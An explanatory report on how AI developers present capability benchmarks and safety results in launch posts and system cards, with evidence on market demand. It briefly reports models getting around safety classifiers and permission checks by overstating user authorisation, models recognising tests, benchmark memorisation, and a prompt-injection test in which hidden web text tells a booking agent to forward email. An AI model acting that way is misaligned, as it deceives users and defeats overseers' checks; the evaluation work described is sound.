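# Headline capability scores in AI model launches, and why safety results rarely sell

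## What scores and documents come with an AI model launch?

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases an AI model, it also publishes test results. These cover what the model can do, such as writing software or answering organic chemistry questions, and the harm it might do or help someone do. The company reports them in a short announcement for the public and a much longer technical document for specialists. Outside testers then publish their own rankings.

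Most results about ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, explain that a metric customarily reduces performance to a single number, and the models with the highest numbers count as the state of the art. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more tests. The page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows Anthropic's newest model in first place out of 74, with 65 points on an index that combines several benchmarks.

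### The launch post and the system card

A launch post is the web page where a developer announces a model to customers and the press. A headline score is a capability result in the post's title, opening paragraphs or main table. Near the top, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

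The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the long technical document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and often its capability tests. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for engineers, says that model's system card is 264 pages long. The card for its predecessor, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, has about 125 pages on risks, safeguards and behaviour, 27 on the model's welfare, and 40 on capabilities. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. Fable is available to everybody and has safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, that stop it from giving some kinds of help. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and only organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly.

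Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself, but it also brought in outside evaluators, including the research group METR. It generally took the scores for rival models from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards. A developer that runs its own tests also chooses the settings, which leaves some room to make the model look better. System cards have fewer and more patient readers than launch posts. These readers include regulators, since Anthropic ties its testing to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. They also include commentators like Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a section-by-section review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) two days after the model's release.

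### Three benchmarks, with a task from each

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. The score is the share of right answers. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. In one physics question, the model must give the acceleration of a ball just after someone throws it straight down, ignoring air resistance. The answer is 9.8 metres per second squared, the same as for a dropped ball.

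GPQA Diamond is harder. David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in 2023 with biology, physics and chemistry questions that specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Skilled people from other fields got about a third right, even with internet access. Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. In one published GPQA example, a chemist reacts methylcyclopentadiene with a ketone, then reacts the yellow product with ethyl acrylate, and the test-taker must work out how many chemically distinct isomers make up the final product.

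SWE-bench, also from 2023, measures how well models fix real software. Its tasks come from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before a human fixed it, and must write the change. The model isn't shown the tests used to grade its change. Some of them fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the change has broken nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In one task from the web framework Django, a login function looks in the database even when the visitor has supplied no username. The two-line human fix makes the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.

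AI developers usually quoted SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner subset of SWE-bench. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) calls SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that AI labs "love to list" in their releases, and welcomes a new run by the benchmark's own team because the results were not self-reported by the labs.

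### Why the headline test keeps changing

A benchmark is useful in a launch only while models score differently on it. It is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU took about three years to saturate: OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which the leading models bunched up near 90%. GPQA followed, after GPT-4 scored about 39% on it in 2023. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in tests by the company Vals AI and ranked only second, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That score includes answers from an older, weaker model, because Fable 5's safeguards block some science questions and Vals AI had turned on the fallback, which sends blocked requests to the other model.

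In February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which means a correct repair could fail on about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole benchmark. Some of the hidden tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

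That many bad problems should cap scores a little above 80%, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included information from the release notes of the later, repaired software. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized from the benchmark. All three could reproduce human fixes or details of the problem text, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login repair above. The models had therefore seen at least some of the problems during training, so a higher score could reflect more exposure to the test rather than more skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

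OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. On the successor's 731 public tasks, the leading score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points, and the other ten or so points of the top score must come from broken ones. Models can pass some broken tasks because, although some tests reject good work, others are so thin that they accept half-finished work.

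The tests that launch posts have added since then are harder or closer to paid work. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains expert questions across many disciplines. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% with tools such as web search, so this exam may also be nearing the end of its usefulness. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's code on whether the person in charge of a project would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%. Aleinikov notes that it reached this score at its second-highest effort setting, for $14.19 a task, and scored 45.7% at the highest setting, for $44.70 a task.

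The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which a model's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The makers of the index reported the first two scores, but the third comes from the model's developer, so the size of the last increase is less certain than its direction.

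### How Arena turns votes into ratings

One well-known leaderboard uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now Arena, a company that also sells evaluations to developers. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

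Arena converts the votes into ratings on a scale that comes from chess. If model A has rating rA and model B has rating rB, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(rA - rB)/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is -100/400, or -0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The higher-rated model's chance of winning is then 1/1.56, about 64%. Equal ratings give 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives ten wins for every loss, about 91%. Arena looks for the ratings that would make the votes it has collected most probable. This allows it to rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided that both have been compared with enough of the same models. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 1,500 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings.

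Few users would notice a small gap in scores. A model that leads by 10 points wins about 51 votes in 100, though it may still rank first. The votes also record people's preferences, and people may prefer an answer that is wrong. Someone who asks for a legal summary may pick the clearer answer, unable to tell that it misstates the law.

### Four kinds of safety result

A safety result measures harmful behaviour, dangerous capability or resistance to misuse. It is harder to interpret than a capability score because a higher number is not always better. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-5 with GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. GPT-5 scores higher on any test of knowledge, but a safety assessor may judge it worse because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not.

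In the most familiar safety tests, testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. On one such benchmark, which Yu and colleagues cite, the 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm but 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so testers also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how often the model refuses those, which is called over-refusal. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model seldom over-refused but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

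Dangerous-capability tests measure how much a model could help someone do serious damage, whether or not it would agree to. Anthropic sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours for demanding research tasks. In the exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed it. Companies can also use tests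 of this kind as advertisements. OpenAI put ExploitBench, which appears in the cybersecurity risk chapter of Anthropic's system card, at the top of its launch post.

A model that behaves well with ordinary users may still give way to an attacker, so testers also try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. For example, a tester might give an agent a hotel to book, plant instructions invisible to people in the web pages it reads, telling it to forward the user's email, and count how often the agent follows them. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for these attacks. The likely victim of such an attack is the customer who runs the agent, whereas a harmful request usually threatens somebody else.

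Measured misbehaviour covers what a model does wrong without an attacker or a harmful request, such as deceiving its user or getting around a restriction. These results are the most open to doubt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over. Anthropic therefore also monitors Mythos 5.1's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

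## Where do launch announcements put capability and safety results?

OpenAI put both capability and safety results in the first paragraph of *GPT-4*, its March 2023 launch announcement. It reported that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and that six months of work had brought its best results so far on factual accuracy and on keeping the model within its guardrails. Further down, OpenAI compared GPT-4's benchmark scores with those of the best models from other developers (86.4% against 70.7% on MMLU, for example), but it compared the model's safety results only with those of its own GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice.

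Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that the largest version beat the best previous results on 30 of 32 academic benchmarks, and included a table comparing its scores with GPT-4's. A safety section near the end named some of the tests Google had used, including a set of 100,000 prompts of varying toxicity, but gave no scores.

*Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) compared the model only with older OpenAI models in its main charts. The safety section came after the benchmark results but had more figures than either of the 2023 posts. The share of deceptive answers fell from 4.8% with the earlier model o3 to 2.1%. The share of sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Four months later, OpenAI made the same kind of comparison for GPT-5.2, which it called better than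 its earlier models at "safe completions", helpful answers that avoid worsening a mental health crisis (Fortune, 2025).

### The Claude Fable 5 post, from top to bottom

Anthropic gave safety much more room when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first sentence of the post introduces a "Mythos-class" model that the company has made safe for general use. The class is named after Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The second paragraph claims the best results on nearly all the capability benchmarks Anthropic tested. The third warns that without safeguards, people could use the model to cause serious damage, and explains that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, will answer queries on some topics. Anthropic says this affects less than 5% of sessions. The press reported both messages. Axios'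 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), for example, opens by describing a safer model that is also more capable than anything Anthropic had released before.

A table then compares Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with other leading models. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended and later abandoned. OODA Loop lists 69.2% for Opus 4.8, 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

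Anthropic follows the table with examples that readers can understand without knowing the benchmarks. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. The model finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. In a blind comparison, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

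The announcement covers alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developer and users intend, in three sentences and a chart. Anthropic reports that an automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, similar to the level in Opus 4.8. The sentences contain no figures and refer to the system card for the full assessment. Comments from early-access customers follow.

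After those comments, Anthropic spends about twice as many words on safeguards as on the capability results. It describes the classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.

This part does have safety figures. Outside hackers who were offered rewards by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. That partner rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model tested, but the only other models Anthropic names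 are its own Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Much of the section is information that customers need about the product. Fable 5 routes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, which a laboratory would want to know before paying for Fable 5. Anthropic concedes that the classifiers will sometimes catch harmless requests and frustrate users. It also tells business customers that it will keep their data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Anthropic had to explain a restriction that customers would notice, so the section's length is poor evidence that it expected safety to attract buyers, although a warning about what a model could do also advertises the model's power.

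### The autumn launches of 2026

OpenAI put alignment in the first sentence of its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, calling it the world's most intelligent and aligned model. Engadget repeated the phrase in its headline, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The announcement presents evidence for alignment soon after the first benchmark scores. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a serious fault, but the comparison includes no other company's models, so it can't establish that Astra is the world's most aligned model.

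Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), from the same month, has safety as the fourth of its six headings. The introduction also mentions safeguards, alongside price and data retention, as something customers had given feedback on.

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presents Google's next flagship as its strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Google first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and wanted to gather their feedback and improve the guardrails before a wider release. That release came 13 days after the first announcement, according to Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Franzen also noted that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Google's previous flagship on a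 test of factual knowledge.

Anthropic opened its November post for Fable 5.2 with what the models had done in testing, including two open problems in black-hole physics and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in 30 hours. The third paragraph mentions safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone. Safety and alignment come under the sixth of eight headings, after performance, coding, cybersecurity and science.

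The capability table in that post compares the new models with rivals. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines of scores, and one of the two new models led on 13 of them. Of the remaining two, Gemini 4 Carbon won a business automation test by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 narrowly won the other. On FrontierCode, where Fable led, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Carbon 41.1%. Several lines had no score for Carbon, so the count of 13 doesn't mean Anthropic beat Google 13 times.

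Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises frontier performance at lower cost and covers safety and alignment under the sixth of seven headings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays a comparison in which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over, so it mentioned a competitor's safeguard as a caveat to a capability score.

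The table compares seven of these launches.

| Launch | Opening claim | Main capability tests | Rivals beside those scores? | Where safety comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Human-level results on professional and academic tests | School and professional exams, academic benchmarks | Yes | First paragraph, then a later section |
| Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Google's largest and most capable model | Academic benchmarks | Yes | Own heading near the end |
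| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI's best system so far | Maths, coding, health | No | After the benchmark results |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A Mythos-class model made safe for general use | Coding, office work, vision, science | Yes | First sentence, a paragraph on alignment, then a long section on safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Google's strongest model | Cybersecurity, coding, office work | Yes | In the limits on early access |
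| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Models for the hardest technical problems | Coding, business tasks, cybersecurity, protein design | Yes | Third paragraph, then sixth of eight headings |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Frontier performance at lower cost | Professional, scientific and legal work | Yes | Sixth of seven headings |

A late heading doesn't prove that a company considers a subject unimportant. OpenAI put pricing and availability last in the GPT-6.2 post, even though buyers care about price. But it had already mentioned lower costs in the opening.

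Capability and safety results differ more clearly in what they are compared with. Six of the seven launches compared capability with rivals' models. For GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared safety with its own earlier models, and Anthropic's paragraph on Fable 5's alignment mentions only one other model, the company's own Opus 4.8. A buyer could learn that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 22 points on a coding benchmark, but not which of the two was more likely to deceive its users. Comparisons with a company's last model are much more useful to somebody deciding whether to upgrade than to somebody choosing between companies.

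### What the system cards contain

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, and its safety chapters come before the chapter on capabilities.

| Part of the card | Pages | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter | 14 | Summary, contents, training data |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attempts to break the safeguards |
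| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias |
| Safety of agents | 11 | Malicious use of coding agents, prompt injection |
| Alignment | 119 | Deception, reckless actions, awareness of being tested |
| Model welfare | 34 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances |
| Capabilities | 56 | Coding, science, office work, languages |
| Appendix | 13 | Welfare interview results, a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam |

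Safety takes up 202 pages, nearly four times as many as capabilities, and none are in the appendix. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI attached GPT-4's system card to the end of a technical report, after the appendix. Page counts somewhat overstate safety's prominence, because safety results take longer to explain. Anthropic covers GPQA Diamond in about a page but spends 14 pages on whether the model can tell that it is being tested and whether this changes its behaviour.

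The other 2026 cards also cover safety at length. Mowshowitz's review follows the Fable 5.2 card through the same sequence of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agents and alignment. OpenAI publishes its cards on a separate website, the Deployment Safety Hub. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared there on launch day, with chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

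These long documents contain results that customers might want and that the launch posts omit. For example, the Fable 5 card reports tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm that run over several messages. Through the programming interface, without extra instructions, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of test conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The margins of error are large, at 14 points either way for Fable 5, so the figures alone don't establish a decline, but Anthropic's experts also judged the new model's handling of the subject slightly weaker overall. In Anthropic's app, where standing instructions guide the model, the rate was 96%. A company building a product on the model without such instructions would need to know about this difference, and Anthropic advises these developers to add similar protections.

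In another test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, and ran each ten times. The model refused about 90% of the malicious requests, down from about 95% for Opus 4.8, and completed 99.6% of the legitimate ones, up from 94.8%. Mythos 5 was therefore more helpful than Opus 4.8 but somewhat easier to misuse. Fable 5 has classifiers on top of this behaviour, so its users would get harmful help less often. Anthropic left the test result out of the single alignment paragraph in its launch post.

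In the card's summary, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview in alignment tests but better than other developers' models, and that it achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. The launch post omits all three results, including the two favourable ones. If Anthropic had only wanted to hide bad safety results, it would have had no reason to leave its best ones out of the post.

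The comparison with other developers' models takes up about two pages of the card. It uses Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour. The tables on self-harm, disordered eating, bias, elections and malicious coding list only Claude models. Anthropic puts the best result in each of these tables in bold, as it might in a table of capability scores.

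The launch post for Fable 5 omitted a restriction that affected what customers were paying for. The post lists three subjects that trigger the model's new classifiers. The system card adds a fourth, the development of advanced AI models, which Anthropic restricted because it worried about speeding up other developers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story and complained that it was in the system card rather than somewhere more prominent. According to OODA Loop, the first version of the safeguard was invisible and made the model less useful for this work by methods such as altering the user's prompt. A researcher could therefore have received worse answers without knowing why. Two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic's apps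 also show which model answered.

Useful capability results can end up in the system card too. Franzen thought the most useful figure for business engineering teams at the Fable 5.2 launch was probably $6.72, the average cost of a FrontierCode task with the model on its "high" setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per unit of text, but at its maximum setting it cost $12.82 a task for nearly the same score. Franzen took both figures from the card. Specialists have to find the results that matter in the card and pass them on to everyone else. They can also use it to challenge the developer, as Mowshowitz did after reading the 5.2 card, when he disputed Anthropic's decision on a risk threshold for autonomous AI. He cited an estimate by METR that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

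### How complete is the reporting?

A long card can still have gaps. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues (2025) searched 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 sources of post-release evaluations for evidence on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and the treatment of workers. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously.

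Some of that difference is expected, since an academic who writes a paper about bias has chosen the subject, while a release report has to cover everything. But outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from or what it spent on content moderation. In the interviews, developers said such disclosures often had low priority unless they helped a product win users or a regulator required them. The interviews are some of the most direct evidence available on why companies report what they do, although they concern social impact and may not apply equally to tests for weapons or deception.

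The Fable 5 card fits the study's findings fairly well. Anthropic devotes 119 pages to alignment but only five to political bias, social bias and elections together. Those five pages do include measurements, such as a standard stereotype test on which Mythos 5 wrongly picked the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, compared with 17 for Mythos Preview. The table of contents lists no section on energy use or emissions. One paragraph covers the people who rate answers and test the model, and in it Anthropic says it believes in fair pay but gives no figures.

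The second check is how much detail a developer gives about its safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to, how it built and graded the test, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance. It also gives a baseline, such as human experts' score on the same questions, and states what result would have changed its conclusion. An outsider can then judge whether a low score means the model is safe or the test was weak.

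Anthropic's cards meet some of these requirements. The Fable 5 card sorts its automated biology tests by threat, separating known weapons from novel ones. One test also had a demanding baseline, AI models built specially for work on proteins. Mythos 5 did better than these models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons didn't meet the last requirement, a stated result that would have changed the conclusion. The gap had already become pressing with Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but said in the model card that this was much less clear than for previous models and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The launch post warns at length about biological misuse but doesn't mention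 the threshold or how close the decision was.

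## What is a top score worth to a developer?

A top score could help a developer win customers, get press coverage, raise its value in investors' eyes, or attract researchers who want to work for a leader. The evidence is best for customers, because several economists have studied which models people use and pay for. It is weaker for investors, and for press coverage and recruits it consists mostly of examples and plausible reasoning.

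A score is also hard to value separately from the model. A developer releases both on the same day, usually with a price and a publicity campaign. If sales then rise, it may be because customers read the score, or because they tried the model and liked it. Putting the score at the top of the launch post helps the developer only in the first case.

### How fast do customers move to a new model?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one account. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily figures from OpenRouter's website between January and April 2025 and focused on the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each model jumped at release and levelled off within a few weeks.

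Claude 3.7 mostly replaced Claude 3.5, while use of rival models barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the top scorers, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, and use of those models did not visibly fall. By releasing a stronger model, a developer may therefore be serving existing customers more than winning new ones. That could still be worth a lot, since some of those customers might otherwise have left.

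Claude 3.7 also sold well without the best scores. With its extended reasoning switched off, it scored 60.4% on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9%. Claude was also more expensive, at $3 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) against $1.25. Claude still got more use in the weeks Fradkin observed, although Google was limiting customers' use of an early version of its model. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, worked better with popular coding tools, or had a stronger brand.

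Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed OpenRouter through the rest of the year and added data on companies that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In December 2025, ten models, none of which had existed in February, accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 and then to versions 4 and 4.5, each time soon after the new model came out. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

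The leading company on OpenRouter also changed during 2025. Anthropic had half of the use early in the year, and Google had just over 40% by the middle. In late August, xAI's share jumped after it released Grok Code Fast 1, which it promoted as a fast, cheap model for coding. xAI had made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and one popular app, Roo Code, offered the model free. A developer can evidently take a large share of use in a week without having the best model.

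The leading developers change less often than the leading models when both are ranked by spending. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's own records up to April 2026, which include what customers paid. Near the end of that period, an average of only 35% of the ten models with the highest spending were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. This is partly because there are far fewer developers than models, but spending also became much more concentrated among a few developers between 2024 and 2026. A developer that keeps releasing strong models can hold its place even though each model's lead may last only a few months.

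### How much more do high scorers charge?

Demirer and colleagues also compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. At that rate, a model that scored ten points higher would cost nearly 50% more.

But the score alone explained only about 10% of the differences in price. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, partly because many companies compete to run them. Many customers still pay more for closed models. They may find them better in ways the index doesn't measure, or prefer a familiar brand, better support or stronger privacy.

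A higher price may not bring a higher profit, since a more capable model may also cost more to run. The premium also fades quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. A developer that could charge a lot for that performance in 2023 could charge almost nothing for it in 2025, so it had to keep improving its models to keep its prices up.

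### What do Arena votes show about demand?

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) estimates how much of the recent improvement in chatbots came from greater intelligence and how much from a more appealing style. It uses votes from about 85,000 English-language comparisons on Arena in 2024 and 2025.

Caoui gives each answer a utility, a number for how much the voter values it:

utility = a × the model's abilities + b × the answer's style + the model's other qualities + chance

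The abilities are the model's benchmark scores, the amount of text it can take in at once, and whether it reasons before answering. Style covers the answer's length, layout, readability and tone. The weights a and b vary between people and between requests, so a table can count for more in a comparison of train fares than in a poem. Voters could also reject both answers, which Caoui takes to mean that neither was good enough. Caoui then fitted the weights to the votes, much as Arena fits its ratings.

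The size of these weights shows how much a better score matters. If two answers are alike in everything else and one of them wins, the chance that it is the answer from the more capable model is

P = 1/(1 + e^(-gap))

where the gap is the difference in utility. A lead of ten points on an index of benchmark scores adds about 0.34 on average, so the more capable model wins about 58% of the time. Extra length can count for more. An answer that is longer by one standard deviation, or roughly 1,200 tokens, gains about 0.69 on average, twice as much as the ten points. Caoui cautions that longer answers may also be more complete, so voters aren't simply rewarding length.

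To study the whole market, Caoui estimated how much value users could get from the models available in July 2024 and July 2025, with a mix of topics taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The value rose from 4.60 to 6.35 units. Caoui then recalculated the 2025 figure as if the new models had kept their better abilities but answered in the average style of 2024, and got 5.66. The share of the gain that came from intelligence was therefore

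(5.66 - 4.60)/(6.35 - 4.60) = 0.61

or 61%. This assumes that people choose the best model for each request. If they stay with one company for everything, the share is 58%. It also depends on the task: intelligence accounts for 71% of the gain in coding but only 56% in practical guidance, such as advice on how to do something.

Benchmarks therefore seem to measure something that people value. But Arena's votes are blind, so a published score can't have influenced them. To draw conclusions about the market from these votes, Caoui assumes that users choosing a model know how each one performs on benchmarks. A developer deciding whether to advertise its scores would need to know whether that assumption is true.

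The value to users is also different from the developer's income. Caoui estimates that choosing a model for each request would be worth $37 a month to each user, using a survey in which Americans valued their use of AI at $98 a month. But only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for a subscription. Arena votes also don't reflect price, habit or brand, and the site attracts more engineers and researchers than an ordinary chatbot does.

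Some users care enough about style to prefer a less capable model. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because people missed the way it wrote.

### Why don't all customers choose the top scorer?

Most usage goes to models that score well below the best. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 60 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, when the best model scored above 70. The median score was 44. Models used for programming had an average score of 51, compared with 32 for translation.

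Customers also paid very different prices for different work. The average price per million input tokens was $1.40 for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal questions. The legal figure is surprisingly low, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, so it may not reflect what law firms pay.

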